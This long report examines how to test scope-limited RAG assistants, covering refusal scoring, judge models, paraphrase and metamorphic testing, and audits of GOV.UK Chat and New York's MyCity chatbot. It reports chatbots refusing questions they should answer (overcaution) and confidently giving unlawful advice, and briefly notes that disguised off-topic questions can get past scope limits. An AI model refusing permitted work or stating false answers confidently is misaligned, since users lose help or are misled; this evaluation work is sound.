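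The instruction raised Opus 5.5's refusal rate by 21 points, but correct answers fell by 19 points and wrong ones by only 2. With c = 4, its score per 100 questions would drop from −170 to −180. A developer who measured only refusals would see a large improvement. On a second set of 300 questions, which required combining facts, correct answers fell by 12 points and wrong ones by 6, so the score would improve. A developer who wants every answer to rest on the documents would welcome the refusals in both sets, but one who wants to prevent false answers would have gained little from the instruction.

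The true error rates are probably lower than those in the table, because the team marked answers by matching text, which can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The questions are also general trivia, and a strong model may be more accurate on common medical facts, so a developer can't use the figures to predict its accuracy on questions about medicines.

### Search can reduce refusals

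Retrieved passages may also lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise decline. When Joren and colleagues attached passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop was appropriate, because many of the passages contained the answer.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using 889 questions that had no proper answer. Each question took several steps of reasoning and depended at some step on a false premise, an unknowable fact or a missing detail. Ten models answered them with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. A refusal counted as correct only if the model identified the flaw.

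Search lowered the rate of correct refusals in nine of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6% to 26.8% and GPT-5.4 from 28.5% to 25.2%. Depending on the model, search undid 20–67% of the refusals that had been correct without it and turned only 4–17% of the other replies into correct refusals. The models had no instruction to refuse, so a deployed assistant with such an instruction might do better.

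Fewer refusals did not always mean more false answers. Claude Sonnet 5 answered as if the question were sound about 47% of the time, with or without search. With search, it also failed to reply to 23% of the questions because it used up the eight searches allowed for each. Testers therefore need a separate category for runs that end without a reply.

Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the irrelevant passages with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the average refusal rate from 24% to 84% and cut wrong answers from 65% to 11%. The message had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which kept answering from memory. The team already knew which questions had no answer in the passages and sent the message for all of them; the automatic detectors they tried caught far fewer. A medical question put to a legal index should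 be easier to detect, since even the best passage will usually be a poor match.

### Models trained for one field

Attaching a knowledge base doesn't change the model, but some developers also fine-tune it, which means training it further on material from their own field. This could make it worse at everything else. The evidence here concerns models trained for medicine, so it is the reverse of the legal assistant's situation.

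*MeditronFO* (2026) fine-tuned six models on medical material and then gave them three general tests. The average score fell for four of the models, including a drop of 10.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model. Most of the loss was on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, such as those about format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, two versions of Apertus lost about 10 points and another model lost 3.6. The other three scored about the same as before or higher.

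Medical training had the opposite effect in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), where the medical models consistently beat their original versions on non-medical tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. The general-knowledge test does include some medical subjects, however. The developers merged models after the extra training, which may have helped preserve older abilities. The listed tests did not include IFEval, so they could have missed some loss of ability to follow instructions.

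Fine-tuning does not have to damage a model's knowledge of other fields, but it can weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. For a legal assistant, that might be worse than forgetting some medicine, because the assistant relies on instructions to decline medical questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model should run the three-way experiment on both the original and fine-tuned versions.

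### Who can mark the answers?

A team of tenancy lawyers can tell whether the assistant refused a medical question, but they aren't qualified to judge whether a dose is correct, so they can use a published set of medical questions with answers. Multiple-choice sets are the easiest to mark, but few tenants will ask questions in that format, and the model's training data may include the questions.

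Outside experts can grade more realistic replies, but detailed grading takes a lot of work. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 18 medical experts made 80,482 annotations on 800 replies, or about 100 per reply. A single verdict per reply would take far less work, and having two experts judge each reply would show how often they disagree. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had two people rate each reply; some raters were volunteers and others were paid $20 an hour. In 18 cases, the raters recorded that there was no scientific way to assess correctness.

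A judge model is much cheaper than human graders, but its reliability depends on the task. In HopRefusalBench, the judge was given the flaw in each question and had to classify the reply as a proper refusal, a false answer or one of several kinds of poor refusal. Its labels matched people's in 75 of 86 cases, or 87%. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used a judge on a system for questions about Korean policy reports. That judge had reference answers, but its labels for whether a reply was a refusal matched people's in only 45 of 80 cases, or 56%.

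A simple keyword rule matched people's judgments in 67 of the same 80 cases. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply was under 400 characters and contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed". The rule probably worked because the instructions for one of the main systems included a standard refusal containing that phrase. A developer whose assistant has a fixed fallback reply could use a similar rule, but it would miss refusals worded differently.

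Judging correctness is harder, and a judge model may be too generous. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same replies as their human raters, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average correctness scores were 0.33 to 0.72 points higher than the human averages for both assistants, inside and outside the domain. For the substance-use assistant, the human average fell from 4.33 in the domain to 4.09 outside it, which may be chance, while GPT-4o's average hardly changed (4.87 and 4.81). If that fall was real, a tester who relied on GPT-4o would have missed it. GPT-4o wrote the COVID-19 replies, but GPT-3.5 wrote those on substance use, so GPT-4o favouring its own work can't fully explain its higher scores.

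The information given to the judge can also affect its marks. Khoeurn and colleagues had their judge mark 100 answers twice, once with a record of the system's attempt to verify each answer and once without it. Five answers got higher marks for correctness with the record, and none got lower marks. It seems best to give the judge only the question, a reference answer and the reply. The lawyers should still have a medical expert check a sample of the judge's verdicts, because its error rate limits how much they can conclude from the results.

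### Partial and hedged answers

Studies classify hedged replies in different ways. In HopRefusalBench, a reply that expresses doubt but then answers the flawed question counts as a false answer. Chandradevan and colleagues put hedged and wrong answers in the same category. Khoeurn and colleagues count hedges separately, which revealed a difference that a yes-or-no measure would have hidden. Their multi-step system never plainly refused any of the ten unanswerable questions. In each of three runs, it hedged on seven to nine of them, admitting that the information was missing and then offering something related. A simpler RAG system refused all ten in every run, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 questions it should have answered.

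The multi-step system would look cautious if a tester counted the hedges as refusals, but reckless if the tester counted them as answers. The line between hedges and ordinary answers is also less certain than the line between refusals and other replies, because the team used keywords to draw both but had people check only the refusals.

For medical questions, a tester can record separately whether the reply declines and whether it makes a medical claim. An expert then marks any claim as correct or wrong, regardless of disclaimers around it. "I only cover tenancy law, but I believe it's 4,000 mg" then counts as wrong, since a tenant may remember only the number. For partial answers, the tester can ask whether the missing part could change what the user does. A reply that gives the limit for a single dose but not for the whole day would fail this standard. Foo and colleagues used a similar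 standard in their test of knowledge-base gaps, where at most a third of the answers were at least partly correct.

### Always decline, or allow accurate answers?

The scoring rule assumes that a refusal costs nothing and that a correct answer is worth one point even when it is outside the assistant's purpose. A developer may disagree with either assumption. If a correct answer is worth v and a refusal costs r, answering pays only if

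vp − c(1 − p) > −r

p > (c − r) / (c + v)

With c = 4, v = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.8 as before. If a developer gives no credit for forbidden answers, v is 0 and the threshold rises to 1, so the system should always decline. If refusing does harm, with r = 1 and v = 1, the threshold falls to 0.6. Much of the disagreement over whether to allow accurate answers is about v and r, which accuracy tests can't measure.

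The case for allowing out-of-domain answers is that a refusal may leave someone without help. If the model is right 95% of the time, a tenant who is refused an answer at midnight may find a less reliable one elsewhere. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) studied 171 questions that 73 patients asked an assistant about their skin-cancer surgery. It warns that refusing whenever information is missing would leave many patients' questions unresolved.

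But the same study shows why accuracy on general medical questions is not enough. Of the questions that needed a response, 41.9% depended on the patient's own situation and not just on the prescribed procedure. The right amount of ibuprofen also depends on the person's age, other medicines and health. A model could score 95% on a reference set and still give dangerous advice to a tenant with a stomach ulcer because it didn't ask about their health. The study's assistant was designed for patients, whereas a tenancy assistant has no reason to collect a tenant's medical history.

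Someone would also have to repeat the medical test after each important change to the assistant, and a tenancy service is unlikely to pay for that.

For most legal assistants, declining is the better default, provided the reply tells the user where to go. The developer can still make exceptions for a few fixed messages that a qualified person has approved, such as telling someone who reports an overdose to call emergency services. These messages can be checked word for word, so nobody has to estimate how often the model would get them right.

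## Does rewording a question change what the system does?

A tenancy assistant that is supposed to decline medical questions has to decline them however a tenant phrases them. The OffTopicEval results showed that deliberately disguising an off-topic question can get a system to answer it. Ordinary rewording usually does less damage. It tends to change a strong model's average accuracy by a few points, but even when the average is steady, the system can get many questions right in one wording and wrong in another. Accuracy can fall further when questions contain misspellings or when the search method depends on exact words.

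### Testing without an answer key

A tester normally needs to know the right answer to mark a reply, and lawyers would need a long time to write an answer key for thousands of tenancy questions. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. They can run a program on any number of inputs but have no easy way to tell whether each output is correct.

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares a program's outputs with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with arithmetic. You may not know the square of a large number, but you know that the number and its negative have the same square. If a program gives different results for the two, at least one is wrong.

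A metamorphic relation is a rule saying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. In their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define it as a relation among two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the system is correct. For paraphrases, the relation is

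if x₂ means the same as x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

Here f(x) is the system's reply to question x, and the equals sign means the replies agree in substance. Other relations require the reply to change. The table gives examples of both kinds for the tenancy assistant.

| Original question | Changed question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "How much notice must a landlord give before entering?" | "how long before coming in does my landlord have to tell me" | Same answer |
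| "How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?" | "whats the max ibuprofen per day" | Declines both |
| "How can a landlord end a tenancy?" | "How can a tenant end a tenancy?" | Different answer |
| "How much can my rent go up in Ontario?" | "How much can my rent go up in Quebec?" | Answers, then declines |
| "How much notice must my landlord give to evict me?" | "How much notice must my employer give to dismiss me?" | Answers, then declines |

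Zheng and colleagues trace two kinds of test to CheckList (2020), a method for testing language software that predates today's chatbots. Invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output, and directional expectation tests change it in ways that should alter the output predictably.

Testers need to change the facts in a question as well as paraphrase it, because a system that gives everyone the same vague reply will pass every paraphrase test. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) used both tests on a RAG system that answered questions about natural hazards from research abstracts. The team generated 1,412 questions, such as how a hurricane might affect a city's power supply. When they paraphrased the questions, the answers changed little, with average consistency scores of 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.86–0.87 for Gemini 2.5. When they changed the hazard or the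 place, consistency dropped for both models, as it should, but less for Gemini. The team suggests that Gemini's answers were more generic, so they still fitted after the facts had changed.

These scores measure how similar the answers are, not whether they are correct. An average of 0.89 also doesn't show how many pairs contradicted each other on an important point.

### Half a million tests with LLMORPH

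*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the free tool used in the largest experiment of this kind. The team went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The tool implements 36 of them for four tasks, including answering questions about a passage. It uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding a random sentence, and a language model for paraphrases.

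In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and a question about which geological features glaciers form. Its instructions were to use only this information and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It correctly declined to answer, writing "unknown", because the sentence doesn't name anything that glaciers form. When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The tool flagged the mismatch without determining which reply was right.

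The team ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The replies broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations. The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that about 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be about 11%. It probably didn't hold evenly, because the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

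Terragni gives three reasons for the false alarms. The change to the input may have altered its meaning, two different replies may both be acceptable, and the software that compares replies makes mistakes. By default, LLMORPH treats two replies as the same if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8. This threshold could also hide real faults, since "24 hours' notice" and "48 hours' notice" are similar phrases with different legal consequences.

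A tester can reduce false alarms by giving less weight to changes that distort the question. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) multiply the failure rate for each kind of change by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their example, a few typing errors cause failures in 33% of tests and leave a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. Heavier damage causes failures in 68% of tests but leaves the text barely readable, with a similarity of 0.11, for a score of 0.07.

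### Running a paraphrase test

A developer can test an assistant's response to rewording in six steps:

1. Choose seed questions, preferably from real users. They should include in-domain questions, knowledge-base gaps and out-of-domain questions.
2. Write several rewordings of each seed to form a paraphrase set.
3. Check that every rewording still asks for the same thing.
4. Put each wording to the system several times, in a new conversation each time, with the same model, documents and settings. Save the retrieved passages as well as the replies.
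5. Compare the replies within each set, first on whether the system answered or declined and then on the substance of the answer.
6. Read the sets in which the replies disagree.

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) shows how thorough the third step can be. The researchers reworded questions about a person's email archive in ten styles and four varieties of English. Software rejected any rewording that lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. A judge model then checked that the rewording asked for exactly the same information. Other checks covered its style and, for some styles, whether a person might type it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) similarly requires prompt variants to keep the task, content and answer format constant, so that all of them measure the same thing.

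A small omission from a reworded prompt can be mistaken for a large effect of wording. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five ways of disputing small models' answers that were meant to be equivalent. The models abandoned their answers 0.9% of the time under one wording and 25–30% of the time under three others. The wordings with high rates left out an explicit request to reconsider. One of them claimed that the model's friends disagreed, and some models replied that they had no friends, which the grader counted as abandoning the answer. Replies that only rejected the premise made up 50–99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

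### An example with 100 questions

Suppose the tenancy developer chooses 100 in-domain questions that the knowledge base can answer, prepares five wordings of each, and gives the assistant each wording once. The table shows invented results for the 500 replies.

| Replies to the five wordings | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 5 correct | 60 |
| 4 correct, 1 refused | 15 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong | 10 |
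| 3 correct, 1 wrong, 1 refused | 5 |
| The same wrong answer 5 times | 6 |
| 5 refused | 4 |

The average accuracy is

(60 × 5 + 15 × 4 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 3) / 500 = 415 / 500 = 83%

The assistant answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly in every wording. For another 20, it answers some wordings and refuses others.

Average accuracy alone shows little about how wording affects the replies. With 100 questions in five wordings each, an accuracy of 83% means that 85 of the 500 replies failed. The assistant would get 83 questions right in every wording if all the failures fell on the same 17 questions, but only 15 if they fell on 85 different questions.

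The same calculation works for out-of-domain questions, counting refusals instead of correct answers. An assistant that declines 95% of 500 such wordings answers the other 25. Those 25 could each come from a different question, in which case a quarter of the questions would have a wording that the assistant answers.

Without an answer key, the developer could still count the switches and work out a minimum number of failures, because replies that disagree can't all be right. If four replies agree and one differs, at least one has failed. Across the whole table, this gives a minimum of 35 failures. The other 50 come from the ten questions on which the assistant always gave the same wrong answer or always refused. Paraphrase testing can't detect these failures because they are consistent across wordings, so the developer needs the right answers to find them.

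The share of questions a system answers correctly in every wording depends partly on the number of wordings, since each one is another chance to fail. Two systems can be compared on this measure only if the tester used the same number of wordings for both. Asking 100 questions in five wordings each also provides less information than asking 500 different questions.

### Wording or chance?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may reply differently to exactly the same question. The 20 switches in the example could therefore come from the rewording, from chance or from both.

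To separate the effect of rewording from random variation, the developer can ask each question five times in its original wording. Suppose the assistant switches between answering and refusing on 8 of the 100 questions in this test, compared with 20 when each question is worded five different ways. Rewording then probably accounts for about 12 of the 20. The comparison is fair because each question is asked five times in both cases.

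Repeating every wording gives a more precise result for each question. Suppose the developer asks two questions in five wordings, ten times per wording, and the assistant refuses each question 20% of the time overall. For question A, it refuses every wording twice in ten attempts. For question B, it always refuses one wording and never refuses the other four. If pⱼ is the refusal rate for wording j and p̄ is the average over all the wordings, the total variation splits into two parts:

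p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ

The average on the right measures chance, and the variance measures the effect of wording. The total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both questions, but it is all due to chance for A and all due to wording for B. For B, the developer should find out what is different about the wording that fails. If the developer had asked each wording only once, A and B could easily have looked the same, with one refusal in five. Even ten attempts leave some noise, so a small difference between wordings may be due to chance.

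*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half the variation in most open-weight models' results to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each version of a prompt was run only once, so the paper describes its measure as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

How much the prompt matters, compared with chance variation between samples, also depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' ideas, while repeated sampling with the same model and prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and repeated sampling explained 34%.

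Many developers reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next piece of text. Zheng and colleagues note that replies can still vary because of differences in software and hardware, so repeating questions is still worthwhile. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures chance variation by asking one wording ten times, and the effect of wording by asking 30 variants at temperature zero. If a model refuses nearly every time, the paper records its variation as undefined instead of zero, because the refusals would otherwise look like perfectly stable answers. In a scope test, refusals are part of the result, so a tester should count them separately.

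### How much does rewording matter?

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known exam sets. They tested 34 models, taking the most probable answer each time. On average, a model's answer changed across the original question and its paraphrases for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the set. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, for instance, 28 did worse, five did about the same and one did better.

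Memorization, rather than poor understanding, may explain part of that drop. The exam sets are public, and a model trained on a question may have memorized the answer to its original wording. Lunardi and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It is less of a concern for questions that a developer has written about a private knowledge base.

The more accurate models were also more consistent among the larger models, but less consistent among the smaller ones. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores of around 24% on all six sets, as would be expected if they always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy.

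Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid marking has exaggerated the effect of wording. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions around each question, varying the wording and answer format. On one science exam, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions when software scored the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model marked the replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point. In most versions, the model had apparently given the right answer but not in the expected form.

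That is a good reason to use a judge model or a person for the comparison, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect on individual questions. When people marked a sample of the replies, all 12 were right or all 12 were wrong for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues treat this as a high rate of agreement, but the other 27% of the questions had a mix of right and wrong replies. That share is within the range that Lunardi and colleagues found, though the two studies changed different parts of the prompt.

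The newest results are better. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-terra on 400 questions about emails, and it answered 92.8% correctly in their original wording. Rewriting a question in a distinctive style, such as an indirect or long-winded one, turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 1.6% of cases for simple questions, but in 4.1% for questions that asked two things at once. The parent who asks about both mould and an inhaler dose may therefore get a less predictable response than someone with a single question.

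The model should have answered nearly all these questions, so the results don't show how often ordinary rewording turns a proper refusal into an answer. A developer has to measure that on their own assistant. Outside testers can try it too, as auditors in New York did when they reworded a question to a deployed chatbot.

### Rewording can change the search

In a RAG system, rewording can affect both the search and the model that reads the results. Chen and colleagues could measure these effects separately because they knew which email contained each answer. When they added chatter around a request, a keyword search placed the right email in its top five results 28 percentage points less often, and accuracy fell by 26 points. With a newer search method, the chatter barely affected the search, and accuracy fell by only 3 points.

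Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants instead of asking for it, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with the newer method. The search found the right email slightly less often, but that explained only part of the loss. The model also misread some requests even when the search had found the right email. A better search method would therefore fix most of the problems caused by chatter, but not all of those caused by indirect requests.

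When the search results didn't include the right email, the model usually gave a confident answer instead of reporting that the information was absent. A rewording that causes the search to miss the right email therefore has much the same effect as a gap in the knowledge base.

When the model decides whether to search, rewording a question can change that decision too. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people reword 600 questions twice each. On one question set, at least one of the two rewordings changed whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose to search in 55% of cases. If a legal assistant skips the search, the tenant gets an answer from the model's training, which may look just like one from the Act.

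Replies can also stay much the same when rewording changes which passages the system finds. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested a RAG system on repair procedures for a large machine. When the questions used synonyms and different verbs, the right passage came first only 10% of the time, yet evaluators found the replies not much worse. Replies written without any passages were not much worse either, which suggests that the model relied heavily on its own knowledge. A tester who compared only the replies would have concluded that the system coped well with rewording. For a legal assistant, it makes sense to compare the cited provisions too.

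### What people actually type

Paraphrases written by language models are tidy and may be easier to understand than what users type. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5 by 5.7. Changes to individual words, such as typing errors, extra spaces and split words, did more harm. The worst of these lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting. But when Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from the most harmful word changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

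Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the mild effect of paraphrases. Models may be better at handling them, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in standard language. A developer who tests only with generated paraphrases can't tell which is true.

Jang and colleagues compared human rewordings with generated ones. The human versions were much shorter, and their wording was harder for the models to predict. On questions that required several steps, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59% to 43% with human rewordings and to 46% with misspellings. These models are small by current standards, so the loss may be smaller for a leading model.

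Some of the loss may also come from changes in meaning. One original question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, but the human rewording asked "who was born first", which changes the natural answer from a film to a person. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the original answer, so a reply that correctly named the director could fail. Human rewordings therefore need to be checked for changes in meaning, just as generated ones do.

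People who write in a second language, or in another variety of English, may phrase questions in ways that neither the developer nor a paraphrasing model would think of. Chen and colleagues used software to apply the grammar of Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English to their email questions. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points. Ordinary grammatical mistakes lowered it by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The software applied every dialect feature it could, so real speakers would probably have less trouble.

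In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but weaker vocabulary and organisation in the request led to weaker writing in the reply. The effect on overall quality was small. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency by a point on a four-point scale improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Writing tasks are also quite different from questions with one right answer.

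Asking a question in another language can change which documents the search finds. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) compared searches for the same student questions in English and Mandarin. The two versions shared an average of 5.7 to 7.5 of the ten documents retrieved for each question, depending on the type of question. Translating the Mandarin into English before the search raised this to between 7.0 and 8.9. A tenancy service with many Mandarin-speaking users could also try translating questions before the search, and its paraphrase sets should include questions written by those users.

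## How are deployed assistants tested, and what have outside checks found?

The British government's GOV.UK Chat and New York City's MyCity chatbot were both built to answer the public's questions about government services from official web pages. The team behind GOV.UK Chat has described its own tests in some detail and published several results, but none for out-of-scope questions. In New York, journalists and auditors tried the chatbot and found that it gave unlawful business advice and refused questions it should have answered. The city took it down in early 2026.

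### How the GOV.UK Chat team tests it

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023. GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system that draws only on guidance published on the site. The official record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, dates from October 2025 and gives the size of the knowledge base as about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

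The team judges each version by six criteria, which it sets out in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

- Groundedness: the reply keeps to the guidance that the search found.
- Relevance and answer rate: the reply addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- Factual completeness: the reply leaves out nothing the user needs.
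- Reliability: the system performs and answers consistently.
- Reputational safety: the system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that would embarrass the government.

The second criterion combines two aims that can conflict, so a tester needs separate figures for in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

The question router is the first check on scope. It uses a language model to pick one of a fixed set of responses, depending on whether the user has sent a greeting, asked for advice or asked something that GOV.UK guidance can answer. A request for advice may be about a government service and still fall outside the assistant's purpose, so the router cannot rely on the subject alone.

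The team tests the router on questions that people have already labelled, and measures its precision and recall. For an out-of-scope label, precision is the share of questions with that label that are out of scope, and when it is low, the assistant wrongly refuses questions that are in scope. Recall is the share of out-of-scope questions that receive the label, so low recall means that more of these questions get past the router.

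A question can fail at three other checks. Pattern-matching software rejects any question that contains an email address, a phone number or a card number, so someone who pastes in a landlord's email address is rejected whether or not the question is in scope. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes a reply. A second guardrail uses a language model to check the reply for advice, tone and quality.

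The team grades answers automatically, using a judge model and a set of questions with ideal answers. The judge model scores how many of a reply's facts are right, how many of the necessary facts the reply includes, and whether it is relevant and grounded in the guidance. Content designers and specialists from government departments also read real conversations. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, helped with red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Once the assistant is in use, monitoring software flags possible problems for people to review.

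### What the GOV.UK pilots measured

The GOV.UK Chat team ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. The table lists the main results from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It also identifies figures that are missing from both the team's posts and the official record.

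| Measure | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test |
| In-scope questions answered | 88% |
| Recorded attempts at misuse blocked | 508 of 508 |
| Share of questions that were out of scope | None |
| Out-of-scope questions declined | None |
| Precision and recall of the router | None |
| Replies that changed when someone repeated a question | None |

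An answer counts as accurate only if it would meet every standard for published GOV.UK content. The remaining 10% are not all false, because many of them answered only part of the question. The team credits the improvement to its own work and to newer models, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The system did not answer 12% of in-scope questions. It may have been right to decline some of these, because the knowledge base lacked the answer, and wrong to decline others. During the first pilot, the team noticed that the wording of some questions stopped the system from answering, so they let it ask users what they meant.

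If the accuracy figure covers only questions that received an answer, the share of in-scope questions that received an accurate answer would be

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

The team doesn't specify this. If its accuracy figure already counts unanswered questions as failures, 79% is too low.

These figures also can't show how often people asked out-of-scope questions. In the app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half the total. The other half could include out-of-scope questions, greetings and unreviewed in-scope questions.

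The 508 blocked attempts don't fill this gap because they were deliberate efforts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply. Most people who ask a tenancy assistant about ibuprofen just want an answer. The count also includes only attempts the team recognised. DSIT notes that the security testers found the system resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee to stop every attempt.

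The assistant became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gives no new figures.

There is little outside evidence about GOV.UK Chat. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister mentioned "independent evaluation" without naming the evaluator or giving any accuracy results. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, generated more than 22,000 questions about public services and compared AI replies with official answers from GOV.UK. It tested general models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, not GOV.UK Chat.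 The same questions could be used to test the government's statement that its assistant is more accurate on these subjects than popular consumer assistants.

### Press tests of the MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. The chatbot used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported how it had answered their questions. According to The Markup's summary, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the chatbot said that a business could take its workers' tips and refuse cash, and that a landlord could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

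Days later, the Associated Press got similar results (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, after assessing the damage and telling customers.

All these questions were within the chatbot's domain, so a test that measured only whether it refused outside questions would have missed the problem. The reporters could not see the retrieved passages, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had misread the right rule or never received it. The city could have checked this in its own records.

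The chatbot was also inconsistent. A lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if the landlord didn't make repairs, and it said no. When The Markup asked twice in the same words, both replies were very different from the one he got. The city might have changed the system in the meantime, or the model's randomness might explain the difference, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The chatbot also told the reporters they could use it for professional business advice, although a new notice on its page warned against this.

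These reports give examples rather than an error rate. The reporters presumably looked for questions that would expose mistakes, so the chatbot may have answered most ordinary questions correctly. But the examples show that it confidently stated the opposite of the law on matters as basic as tips and wages, a serious fault in a tool for employers.

Eric Adams, then the mayor, kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city strengthened its warnings and improved some answers. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. That may have prevented some wrong answers, but it risked making the chatbot refuse questions it should have answered, and auditors later found many such refusals.

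### The Comptroller's audit

In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general by adding material from its 311 information service. The Comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, examined the chatbot that year as part of a wider audit of the MyCity website and published the results in December (New York City Comptroller's audit report on MyCity, 2025).

The chatbot had refused questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, all of which it should have answered. Its standard reply included "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." This reply was worse than a plain "I don't know", because it implied that the city doesn't deal with rubbish collection. A user who believed it might not have looked elsewhere on the city's website.

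The agency's own weekly report listed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them (48%), including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The audit doesn't explain how the agency chose the questions. If staff picked out conversations that looked faulty, the refusal rate for all valid questions would have been lower.

The auditors then tried the chatbot themselves. They asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from its property line and received the standard refusal. When they asked the same question again, they got a detailed answer. The query "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" got no useful reply, but "any summer camp park program for 5 year old kid" got a detailed one. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the outcome.

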